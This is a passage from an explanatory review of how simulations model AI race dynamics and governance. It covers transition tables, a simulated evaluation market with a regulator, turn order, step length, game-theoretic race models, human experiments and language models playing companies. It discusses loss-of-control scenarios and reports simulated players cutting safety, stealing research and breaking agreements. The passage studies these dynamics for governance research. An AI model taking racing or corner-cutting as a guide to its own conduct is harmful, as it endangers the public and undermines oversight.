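The one-off improvement in the last row delays loss of control by at most two years. Halving the growth rate delays it by up to six years, so the runs that stay below the line for ten years are those whose incident happened in the first two years. A change to the rules could also produce the original 17%. If the law capped the gap at 2.5, the same runs would stay below the line, but most would end with a wider gap and more frequent incidents.

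Changing the trigger has an equally large effect. If the law comes on a fixed date instead, nobody loses control when that date is year 5, but everybody does when it is year 7. If a government passes the law as soon as it measures a gap of 2, and its measurement is right, it acts in year 4 and every run is safe. If it can see only two-thirds of the true gap, it doesn't act until the gap is 3.

### Memoryless transitions

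A blog post from March 2025 uses transition tables, one for each of four scenarios, to simulate how society adopts AI between 2025 and 2050. Society can be in one of six states: emergence, acceleration, normalisation, pushback, domination, and a final state that covers both collapse and a merging of people with machines. In the model, AGI arrives when AI reaches certain capabilities, such as improving itself and replacing human decision-makers in important fields.

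AGI arrives by 2050 in 59.8% of runs in the scenario with slow progress and strong global regulation, and in 95.3% of runs in the scenario with rapid progress and fragmented governance. It arrives on average about 13 years into the run in the first scenario and six years in the second. These results look further apart than the assumptions needed to produce them. A constant chance of 3.6% a year would give 59.8% over 25 years, and 11.5% a year would give 95.3%. Few people could say confidently which yearly chance is closer to the truth.

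A transition table of this kind is *memoryless*, meaning that the chance of the next move depends only on the current state. If pushback has a 20% chance of ending each year, it lasts five years on average, but a pushback that has lasted ten years is no more likely to end in the next year than one that has just begun. Earlier states have no effect either, so a second acceleration after a decade of protests and moratoriums has the same prospects as the first, even though the protests would probably have left laws and inspectors in place.

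Modellers can add memory by splitting states, for example by distinguishing "acceleration" from "acceleration after a pushback" or by counting the years spent in each state. But every new state adds a row of probabilities to estimate. The worked example avoids this by including the gap as a state variable. The hazard depends only on the current gap, but that gap reflects how long governance has been falling behind.

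The life-cycle model uses a simpler correction, a *time gate*, which sets the probability of a transition to zero before a certain date. It also requires technical milestones before society can enter the later states. Without such limits, a few chance transitions could take a run from early curiosity to AI domination in a couple of years. The earliest arrival of AGI is 2028 in all four scenarios. A shared time gate would produce this match, so the date probably reflects these limits more than the likely pace of AI development.

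The model keeps governance fixed throughout each scenario, which is its main weakness for studying events. Society can enter the pushback state, but pushback never turns a fragmented world into a coordinated one. The percentages therefore compare worlds that differed from the start, and can't show whether a crisis would move the world from one scenario to another.

### A simulated market with a regulator

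*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, developed mainly at Stanford University, simulates the market for AI models over 40 monthly rounds and includes a regulator that responds to what happens. Six companies, modelled on real ones but given invented names, compete for 51 groups of customers. An evaluator tests their models on benchmarks, a media outlet reports the news, and four types of funder supply money. The decisions of the companies, funders and regulator are made by language models in one version of the simulation and by fixed rules in the other.

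Each round follows the same order:

1. The companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product, and their models improve.
2. The evaluator tests the models and publishes a leaderboard.
3. The companies compare their scores with what they expected and revise their beliefs about what each benchmark rewards.
4. The program draws incidents, and the media outlet covers the month's news.
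5. Customers decide whether to switch, then the regulator decides whether to intervene, then the funders allocate money.

New funding and any regulatory action reach the companies at the start of the next month. The regulator therefore sees this month's incidents but can't affect this month's research.

Incidents arrive at random, with a probability that depends on the company. Leaving aside its past incidents and any sanctions, the monthly probability is

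0.2 × (1 − 1.5 × safety share of budget) × (0.3 + 1.5 × market share) × √(market size)

within limits of 2% and 50%. The market size starts at 1 and grows by 3% a month. A company with 40% of the market that spends 20% of its budget on safety starts with a 12.6% chance of an incident each month. Doubling its safety spending would reduce this to 7.2%. If it changes nothing, growth in the market raises the chance to about 23% by the last month.

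The formula uses the share of the budget that goes to safety, not how safe the company's models have become. If a company spent years making its models safe and then cut its safety budget, it would be at high risk within three months, because the simulation averages spending over that period. In reality, past safety work would presumably still offer some protection, as the stock of safety knowledge does in Gan's model.

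When an incident happens, the program draws how severe it is. The last column shows how much the incident reduces customers' satisfaction with the company, on a scale where a perfect model would score 1:

| Severity | Share of incidents | Initial loss of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 50% | 0.01 |
| Moderate | 31% | 0.05 |
| Major | 12% | 0.10 |
| Critical | 7% | 0.20 |

The loss is slightly larger for companies with a large market share, and it shrinks by 30% a month, so only about an eighth of it remains after six months. The effects on the market can last much longer, because a company that loses customers also loses revenue for research. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month. By the end of the run, up to 15 months later, the company had recovered to about 68% of the market. The modellers drew on cases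 such as the Boeing 737 MAX and designed the simulation so that critical incidents could cause lasting losses. This run therefore illustrates that assumption but isn't evidence for it.

Incidents also keep the market more competitive. When the modellers removed them, the usual leader ended with 78% to 82% of the market, compared with 59% to 74% in matching runs with incidents. This result comes from only four runs, although the leader's share rose in all four.

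### The regulator's ladder

The regulator responds to the rate of incidents, with thresholds of 5%, 15% and 25% for its low, medium and high responses. It has a ladder of interventions. In the version with fixed rules, each has its own waiting period:

| Intervention | Waiting period | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request voluntary commitments | 3 months | Companies say more about safety in public |
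| Publish an advisory | 4 months | Cautious and corporate customers trust the leaderboard 10% less |
| Require safety disclosure | 6 months | Research becomes 5% less efficient |
| Commission an audit | 8 months | Research becomes 15% less efficient for three months |
| Impose a sanction | 10 months | Research becomes less efficient and funders give 10% less |
| Launch an emergency investigation | None | Immediate action after a critical incident |

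When a language model plays the regulator, the program enforces only a three-month gap after any intervention.

Most interventions on the ladder change growth rates by slowing research or making money scarcer. Audits, sanctions and emergency investigations come closer to changing the rules, because they also set a minimum for the company's safety spending. An active sanction also reduces the company's chance of an incident by a quarter. But audits are advisory, so the regulator can't keep a dangerous model off the market. The simulation can therefore show the effects of regulation that makes development more expensive, but not of regulation that forbids it.

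The waiting periods reflect how slowly real agencies act, and they can matter as much as the thresholds. In the run with the 36-point loss, the audit came five months after the incident, when customers had already punished the company. The companies' language models receive no direct information about interventions, only about their consequences, such as slower research. A simulated company therefore can't change its behaviour as soon as it learns an audit is coming, as a real one probably would. Removing the regulator had no consistent effect on market concentration, but the modellers had too few runs to detect a small effect.

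### What happens when benchmarks are private

The main experiment in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* changes a rule before the run starts, rather than through an event. AI companies can tailor their models to a public benchmark, so evaluators sometimes keep the questions private, as a *holdout*. The modellers tested whether holdouts bring benchmark scores closer to customers' experience. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark.

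Making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten of them and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When language models made the decisions, the gap widened on the same three benchmarks in all ten sets of runs. The version with fixed rules produced the same direction of change on 12 of the 13.

This happens because the private questions test a slightly different mix of skills. Suppose a model scores 0.7 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge. If a public medical benchmark puts 30% of its weight on reasoning and 70% on knowledge, the model scores 0.56. If the private version puts 45% on reasoning and 55% on knowledge, the model scores 0.59, though it is no more useful to a doctor. In the simulation, companies put more of their research into reasoning than into knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole reward it more, so the private medical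 test rewards them for the wrong strength.

This is a useful warning that secrecy doesn't automatically make a test more accurate, but the modellers set the weights of the private tests by hand, and it isn't known whether real private tests shift credit in this way. At least 93% of the effect in the version with fixed rules came from scoring the same models with different weights. The simulation still contributes something, because the calculation depends on the models' abilities at the end of the run, and using their starting abilities gives the wrong direction for three benchmarks. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When the modellers added a test of specialist knowledge at the start, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning no longer widened in the version with fixed rules. The result is hard to check against reality because nobody can observe the true abilities of real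 models.

### Who acts first

Events that happen in the same month still need an order, and that order can decide the outcome. Suppose two companies, one developing AI safely and the other quickly, always copy each other's latest choice. If both choose at the same moment, they swap approaches every month forever. If the safe company chooses first, it switches to developing quickly, as the other already does, and both stay fast. If the fast company chooses first, both stay safe.

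In *synchronous* updating, every agent decides based on the previous step, and all the changes take effect together. In *asynchronous* updating, agents act one at a time and see what earlier agents have done. *Timing matters* (Radax and Rengs, 2010) reviews what happens when modellers switch between them. In one famous model, players on a grid repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them. Regular patterns of cooperation appear when all the players update together, but cooperation quickly collapses when they act at different times, so the patterns came from synchronous updating rather than from anything about the players.

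Even small changes to when agents act can alter a model's results. The economist Robert Axtell built a model of how companies form and grow that matched data on American firms well. In it, each agent acted once per step on average, with some acting twice and others not at all. When Axtell made every agent act exactly once per step, the relationship between a firm's size and its growth rate reversed.

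The order in which agents act doesn't always matter. Radax and Rengs tested a simple model of segregation, in which people move house if too few of their neighbours resemble them, and found that changing how the agents took turns made hardly any difference. They expect order to matter more when an agent's success depends on what others do, as it certainly does for companies in a race.

Language models can be very sensitive to order too. In *Position* (2026), four AI agents, playing a regulator, a risk manager, a consumer advocate and a data scientist, took turns considering the same 5,760 applications. With a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 97.8% depending only on the order in which the agents spoke. It was lower when the regulator or the risk manager spoke early. A simulated government that consults its advisers in a fixed order could therefore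 be strict or lenient because of that order rather than the policy under study.

The modeller can deal with this by shuffling the order at every step, so that no agent always benefits from going first. Radax and Rengs also describe letting the agent with the most to gain act first, which might suit a company about to lose its lead. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of how opinions spread, describes a way to move gradually between the two kinds of updating, by updating a random fraction of the agents at each step, from one agent up to all of them. If the results stay the same across these fractions, they probably don't depend on the order. At a minimum, readers need to know which order a model uses. *VISA* (2026), a standard format for describing agent-based simulations, has modellers record the order in which agents act and, separately, the condition that triggers each function.

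### The length of a step

The worked example has an exact answer because it draws the date of the incident directly. Most simulations check for events at fixed intervals instead. Suppose the program performs these operations once a year: it draws whether there is an incident, with a probability equal to the hazard rate; the government passes its law if there was one; and the gap widens by 0.5 unless the law is in force. Running the same program with monthly steps, or letting the gap widen before the government acts, changes the share of runs that lose control:

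| | Government acts before the gap widens | Government acts after the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly steps | 15% | 30% |
| Monthly steps | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Exact answer | 16.5% | 16.5% |

With yearly steps, moving the government's turn doubles the share because the gap has an extra year to widen after the incident, rather than the extra month it would have with monthly steps. The problems of turn order and step length therefore partly overlap, and shortening the step reduces both.

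The 15% in the first row is close to the exact answer only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The program uses the gap at the start of each year, which makes incidents too rare. It also treats a hazard of 0.5 a year as a 50% chance of an incident that year, which makes incidents too common, since the correct figure is 39%. Correcting only the second error would raise the share to 22%, further from the exact answer.

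Epidemic models have the same difficulty. *The limitations of discrete-time approaches to continuous-time contagion dynamics* (2016) finds that stepwise versions can be badly wrong when infection or recovery is likely within a single step, and that the error disappears as the step shrinks towards zero. Modellers can check whether a step is too long by halving it, running the model again and seeing whether the result changes noticeably.

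A shorter step isn't always more realistic. A parliament that meets twice a year acts in steps, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* uses monthly rounds partly to match budget cycles and benchmark releases. Halving the step in such a model would also let the agents act twice as often, unless the modeller kept their decisions on the original schedule.

### Triggers on the speed of change

A government might want to act when AI is improving unusually fast, rather than when it reaches a particular level. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes such triggers, based on the rules that require banks to hold more capital during a lending boom. The main component of its proposed "Capability Surge Index" is the recent rate of change in a measure that multiplies the computing behind each AI system by how independently the system acts and by how widely companies use it. Safety requirements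 would tighten when the index rose and relax when it fell, although officials would make the final decision.

One reason to use a moving threshold is that companies can exploit a fixed one. They may hold a system just below the threshold, or rush to cross it before stricter rules apply. To simulate a moving threshold, the modeller has to store past values of capability, because the current state alone is no longer enough to determine whether the event is triggered.

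The modeller must also choose how many months to average over. Suppose growth in capability suddenly rises from 5% to 10% a month, and the trigger is average growth of at least 8%. With a six-month average, the trigger takes four months to fire, by which time capability has risen by 46%. With a three-month average, it takes two months and capability has risen by 21%, but measurement errors affect the average twice as much, so there are more false alarms. Mehta suggests matching the averaging period to how quickly AI capabilities double, from a few weeks to a few quarters, and adding an immediate trigger when a system passes a test for a dangerous capability.

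That second trigger is important because steady growth can also be dangerous. In the worked example, the gap widens by 0.5 units every year, so a trigger set at 0.6 units a year would never fire, even though the hazard rises each year until the run ends in loss of control.

Relaxing the rules when growth slows can also create cycles. If controls cut growth from 10% to 4%, the average eventually drops below 8%, the controls end, and growth returns to 10%. A simulated government that follows the trigger literally will repeat this cycle indefinitely, though a real one might anticipate it. Setting a lower threshold for lifting controls than for imposing them makes such cycles less likely.

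*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* already uses the speed of change as a trigger, though for benchmarks rather than laws. The evaluator normally introduces a new benchmark every four months. If the top score on an existing one rises by less than 0.005 in each of three consecutive months, the next benchmark arrives early, two months later. This happens at least once in about two-thirds of runs. It doesn't seem to affect the main finding. When language models make the decisions, private testing narrows the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks, both in runs with an early benchmark and in runs without one.

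## How do simulated companies and governments choose what to do?

In the toy model, a company that isn't comfortably ahead of its rival moves staff from safety to research. This rule is made up, and a different one could lead the companies to stop racing. Modellers who want a better-founded rule can work out which choice would benefit a company most, or have people play the companies and record their decisions. More recently, modellers have also had language models make the decisions, which raises the question of whether the language models understand the game.

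### Teams that choose once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) uses a short model to derive behaviour from payoffs. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

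A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x ÷ μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds x to the chance that its AI causes a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1 ÷ n. The gain and the loss balance when

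s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The probability of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if the formula gives a safety level above 1. With μ and e both at 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. Doubling μ, so that skill matters more relative to cutting corners, has the same effect.

More information makes this race more dangerous. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A disaster makes a team worse off only if that team wins, so a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by dropping its precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

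### How racing spreads

A simulation with many steps needs agents that can change their strategies. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium.

Two companies at a time race towards a prize of 10,000, which takes 100 rounds of safe work to reach. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast, so it finishes in about 67 rounds. In every round the companies also share a market worth 4, in proportion to their speed, and a safe company pays 1 for its precautions. An unsafe company may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The last column below uses a 60% probability for this setback.

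| Own choice | Rival's choice | Income from one round | Average per round, with the prize and the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 61 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 31 |

For example, two safe companies share the prize, worth 50 a round to each, and each earns 1 more from the market. An unsafe company with a safe rival gets the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, worth 150 a round, plus 2.4 from the market, but keeps it only 40% of the time. A company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Yet two unsafe companies get 31 each, 20 less than they would if both were safe.

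Now suppose that a population of 100 companies is evenly split. The safe ones average about 26 and the unsafe ones about 46. When a company compares itself with another, it copies the other's approach with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × difference in payoff))

A safe company that meets an unsafe one therefore switches 88% of the time, while an unsafe company that meets a safe one switches only 12% of the time. If a single company turns unsafe in an otherwise safe population, it earns about 10 more than the others, who copy it 74% of the time when they compare themselves with it. Racing spreads as a result, even though it makes the whole population poorer.

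The outcome depends on how likely a setback is and on how much faster unsafe development goes. If s is now the speed of an unsafe company relative to a safe one, a population of safe companies earns more than a population of unsafe ones when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. But imitation favours safety only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, this gives three ranges:

| Risk of a setback | Better for the companies as a group | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
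|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Companies earn less |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Companies earn more |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

Han and colleagues also included companies that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Adding these companies did not change the boundaries in a short race. The boundaries did shift when more than two companies raced at once, because one reckless company is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones. The middle range then extends to higher levels of risk, and safety no longer spreads by itself even when the risk is high.

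Enforcing safety is harder than the table suggests. In the basic model, an inspector who catches an unsafe company takes away its market income for that round. At a 60% risk, catching the company every round reduces its payoff from undercutting a safe rival only from 61 to 60, because nearly all of that payoff comes from the prize. For imitation to favour safety, a fine charged whether or not the company suffers a setback would have to exceed about 20 a round. A modeller who gives the regulator only small penalties therefore nearly guarantees that regulation will fail in the simulation.

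The regulator also needs to know which range it is in. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, points out that data on a technology's risks are usually scarce early on, and that sanctions applied regardless of risk can suppress useful innovation. The advice can reverse in a very long race. If the prize is a million rounds away, it is worth only 0.01 a round, so market income matters much more, and safe behaviour spreads even where the risk is low enough that the companies would earn more by going faster.

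However, "better" here means better for the companies. At a 30% risk, two unsafe companies earn 54 each and two safe ones earn 51, so by this standard they should be left alone. But being unsafe earns each company only about 3 more per round, and a setback happens 30% of the time, so the conclusion would reverse if a setback harmed the public by more than about 10 per company per round. Han and colleagues examined setbacks that also hurt the other racers, but the model has no payoffs for people outside the race. If a technology's accidents could harm everyone, the lowest range is probably much narrower than 0% to 33%.

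### Companies that can watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed of AI development at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' full speed. When the more capable company's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

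Suppose that both companies' profits grow by 20% a year at full speed, and that safety research advances at half that speed. If the companies go only as fast as safety research, their profits grow by 10% a year. Racing together adds 10 percentage points, so both gain from it unless it carries a yearly chance of disaster above 10%. The companies count only their own lost profits, so they would accept a 9% chance of disaster every year.

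Even when two companies would both prefer to go slowly, each may be tempted to pull ahead. Each may still hold back because the other would race to catch up, so a lead wouldn't last. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend only on the current situation. When the hazard is high, racing is not an equilibrium, but a form of mutual restraint that they call pacing is. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so a modeller can't derive the companies' behaviour from their payoffs alone and has to add an assumption, such as what each company expects the other to do.

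Information about capabilities helps here, unlike in the race between teams that choose once. If a company can keep a new system to itself for some months before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The two results differ because a team that chooses its safety level once can use the information only to decide how much risk to take, while a company that keeps choosing can also use it to check that its rival is holding back. AI companies make such decisions repeatedly, so the result that favors transparency seems more relevant to them, provided that they can slow down when they see a rival do so.

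### People in the same race

Payoff rules show what would happen if companies responded to payoffs as the modeller assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond by recruiting participants online, pairing them up and having each play a company. The analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs.

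The income from each round was 1, 0.6, 2.4 or 2, as in the table above. A safe choice moved a participant forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points. A setback could then take away everything the winner had, with a probability equal to the winner's share of unsafe choices times a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who made unsafe choices in a third of the rounds had a 30% risk under the 90% maximum.

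Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions, and both failed. They expected participants to be more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%. The incentive was large, since a participant who was always unsafe against a rival who was always safe could expect about 12 points with the higher maximum and 49 with the lower one. But participants made unsafe choices almost equally often in both cases. The researchers also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to make more unsafe choices, but they didn't.

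The researchers then searched the data for what did predict unsafe choices, and the clearest predictor was the rival's previous move. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Participants whose first choice was unsafe also tended to be unsafe later.

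The evidence for the effect in the title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is weaker. After a round in which both participants had been safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis accounts for first-round choices. After a round in which the participant had been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimate is that being further ahead increased those odds.

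The design also gave participants who were behind a reason to be unsafe. Only those who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone sure to lose could collect the higher income from unsafe choices at no risk. A company losing a real race can still cause an accident. If the company would suffer the consequences, the experiment may exaggerate how reckless it would be.

The failed prediction about risk is perhaps the most useful result for a modeller. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the experiment with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move but differ in their first move. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that when players strongly imitate successful ones, the model predicts unsafe choices 98% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% of the time at 90%. Real participants showed no such switch. The model fitted best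 when imitation was so weak that players would copy a strategy with a 20-point lead only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Simulated companies that respond sharply to payoffs can therefore produce tipping points that real people would not.

Anonymous participants playing for points may not behave like executives with advisers and shareholders. But the experiment suggests a rule to try, in which a company does what its rival did last and gives less weight to the size of the risk.

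### What teams do when they can do anything

Intelligence Rising, the role-playing game mentioned earlier, puts almost no limits on what players can choose, whereas participants in the experiment could only be safe or unsafe. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. On each turn, which covers two years, a team describes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and may keep some secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

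*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports what three facilitators observed in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. The companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. Teams stole or sabotaged each other's research. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from completing the most advanced AI. Agreements to slow down were rare, and players often broke them. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such an AI the option of waiting. No team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players worked on AI risk or were training to.

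In Intelligence Rising, a company that is behind can go faster, steal the leader's AI, or persuade its government to intervene, so a large lead may make the world less stable. Governments can also merge with companies, and the Chinese teams did this more readily than the American ones. Most race models leave out theft and government intervention. In the evolutionary game, for example, a company that is behind can only go faster.

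It is hard to know how much of this is evidence about the real world. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Slow, reactive governments are therefore partly an assumption. The facilitators also helped design the game, decided the results of the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had filled in their standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. It is more surprising that no team waited, since waiting was always an option, but the players had nothing real to lose.

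The games are more useful for identifying possible actions than for estimating their probabilities. After 43 games, a modeller has good reason to let simulated companies steal from each other and break agreements, but still needs other sources to estimate how often they would do so.

### Language models as players

Language models can also describe actions in their own words, and they can play thousands of games without getting tired. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L (2026), in *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation*, had each of four AI companies played by its own model: Claude for Anthropic, GPT for OpenAI, Gemini for Google DeepMind and DeepSeek-Chat for DeepSeek. The companies compete for computing power, capital and influence. One turn represents a year:

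1. The computing available in the United States and China grows, and any shock scheduled for that year happens. One shock, for example, brings tariffs on AI hardware, and another brings a breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work.
2. Each language model writes out its reasoning and proposes up to two actions, without seeing the others' proposals. It can also send short messages to the other companies.
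3. A jury checks that each proposal fits the rules and the company's stated values. A company can revise its proposal twice before it loses its turn.
4. The program carries out the actions.
5. A second jury scores how well each company behaved and how well the world is doing.
6. A third jury adjusts the values of the two governments, such as their tolerance for risk, by up to five points on a scale of 100.

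Each jury consists of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The governments don't choose actions. Their resources grow automatically, and the companies and the third jury raise or lower their values.

A company's overall score is a weighted sum of its resources and the jury's score for its behaviour. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L report that the weights heavily influenced the outcomes. The language models bought chips and invested when resources counted for more, but sent more honest messages and held back in the race for computing power when behaviour did.

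An invented example shows how easily the weights can change a company's choice. Suppose that buying chips scores 70 for resources and 40 for behaviour, while holding back scores 50 and 80. If resources have 80% of the weight and behaviour has 20%, buying chips wins by 64 to 56. If those weights are reversed, holding back wins by 74 to 46. The real companies have no such formula, so somebody has to judge how much they care about each goal before the simulation can predict what they will do. A modeller makes the same judgement when writing down a payoff table.

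Other results are also hard to interpret. Claude consistently improved its company's position the most, but it is also one of the three judges. The other two are GPT and Gemini, and DeepSeek's model never judges. DeepSeek's model kept moving towards openness and democracy, against the values it had been given, and the developers aren't sure why. The menu of seven actions doesn't include skimping on safety or signing a verifiable agreement, so the simulation can't show the choice that is central to the race models. The developers ran dozens of games, each lasting three simulated years, and call their findings preliminary.

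*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler game, so the language models' choices can be compared with the payoffs. Language models play a user who decides whether to trust an AI product, a developer who decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator who decides whether to enforce the rules. GPT-4o played all three roles in some games, and Mistral Large played them in others. Both models are now well behind the best available.

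In one version, the user trusts the product only if the regulator has a reputation for being strict. The regulator receives a payoff of 4 when the user adopts the product and nothing otherwise. Strict enforcement reduces this payoff by 0.5 in some games and by 5 in others. With a safe developer, a strict regulator therefore ends up with 3.5 or −1, while a lenient one always gets 0. A regulator that cares only about its payoff should be strict when the reduction is 0.5 and lenient when it is 5.

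In single-round games, neither language model followed this pattern. At both costs, GPT-4o tended towards trust, safe products and strict enforcement, while Mistral Large tended towards distrust, unsafe products and lenient enforcement. Each model's choices therefore matched the payoffs at only one of the two costs. In ten-round games, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered.

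Someone who had run the games only with GPT-4o might have concluded that publishing regulators' records builds trust in AI, while someone who had used only Mistral Large might have concluded the opposite. Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a language model to choosing which people to recruit for an experiment. The problem is arguably worse with language models, because recruiting more people from a population makes the sample more representative, while running the same model more often doesn't.

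### Do the players understand the game?

A language model can return a valid move without having worked out what the move will do. *Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, therefore tested understanding before interpreting behaviour. It used the race from the experiment with people, and put 41 questions about it, in several wordings, to a small language model called Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Correct answers |
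|---|---|
| Look up the payoff from one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model got the rules right but often made mistakes about who was ahead and how much risk each company had built up. If it played unsafe after falling behind, a reader might attribute the move to fear of losing, even though the model may not have registered that it was behind. The same study found that irrelevant details could change its moves. One test replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with code letters and used different stories to describe the same game. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P stood for the safe choice, but none did when Q stood for it.

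Qwen2.5-7B is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the leading models would probably do far better on the questions. The study didn't give them the same audit, but it did have several newer models play the race. In the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time, GPT-5-nano 17%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human rate, at 54%, but the rival's last move, which was by far the best predictor of what people did next, was of very little use in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano did.

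Most of the language models also varied much less in their play than people did. The study found eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. None of the patterns fitted 13% of the races, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's. If one language model plays every company in a simulated industry, the companies will therefore probably be too alike. There may be no reckless company among them, although one can be enough to make the others cut corners in a race.

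Better understanding won't remove the dependence on the prompt. The researchers added a sentence describing the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 82 points for Claude Opus 5. Among people, measured risk appetite made almost no difference. The language models were following an instruction, as they should, but this means that a modeller who writes "you are an ambitious chief executive" may have determined the simulation's result.

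### Choosing between rules and language models

Fixed rules let a reader trace a result to its cause. The 78% boundary in the evolutionary game comes from the formula 1 − 1/(3s), and anyone who thinks unsafe development is three times as fast as safe development can recalculate it as 89%. But agents with fixed rules never do anything the modeller hasn't thought of. For example, a company that falls far behind won't steal a rival's AI unless the program has a rule for stealing it.

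A language model can propose the theft by itself, but only if the simulation allows it. A player that has to pick from seven actions isn't much freer than one that follows a rule. If players can propose anything, somebody has to decide whether each action succeeds. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator decides. A program would need another language model as referee, and that model's judgements would also depend on its prompt and version.

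The version of the AI model playing a company can also affect the results. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L found that newer versions of a model outperformed older ones at their game, so a company may dominate a simulation just because the newest model played it. If the developer later withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the run. Researchers can avoid this by using models with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

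Fixed rules are usually the better starting point for comparing policies, because the modeller can be sure that a difference in the results comes from the policy and not from a change in the wording of a prompt. The modeller can then use language models to test whether the result holds when agents behave less mechanically. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* has a mode of each kind, which makes this comparison fairly easy. If the two modes give different results, the policy's effect depends on how companies make decisions, but the difference does not show which mode is closer to real companies.

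Open-ended play can also suggest better rules. Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy to their evolutionary model that starts unsafe and then copies the rival, because their participants' behaviour suggested it. This strategy, which earlier race models had often left out, became the most common in the population when the maximum risk was 60% and imitation was strong.

A language model is more than a stand-in for a person when the simulated company or government itself uses AI to help decide how fast to develop AI or how to regulate it. Buscemi and colleagues designed their study partly with this possibility in mind. To simulate such an organisation, a modeller would want the same language model and instructions that the organisation uses. The simulation would then also have to reproduce the model's sensitivity to prompts and versions.

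## Why do runs of the same model end so differently?

Runs of the same model end differently partly because their parameters differ and partly because of chance. Research can narrow the plausible range of a parameter, for example by measuring how much misbehaviour monitors miss, but it can't predict the month in which an accident will happen.

### Separating luck from parameters

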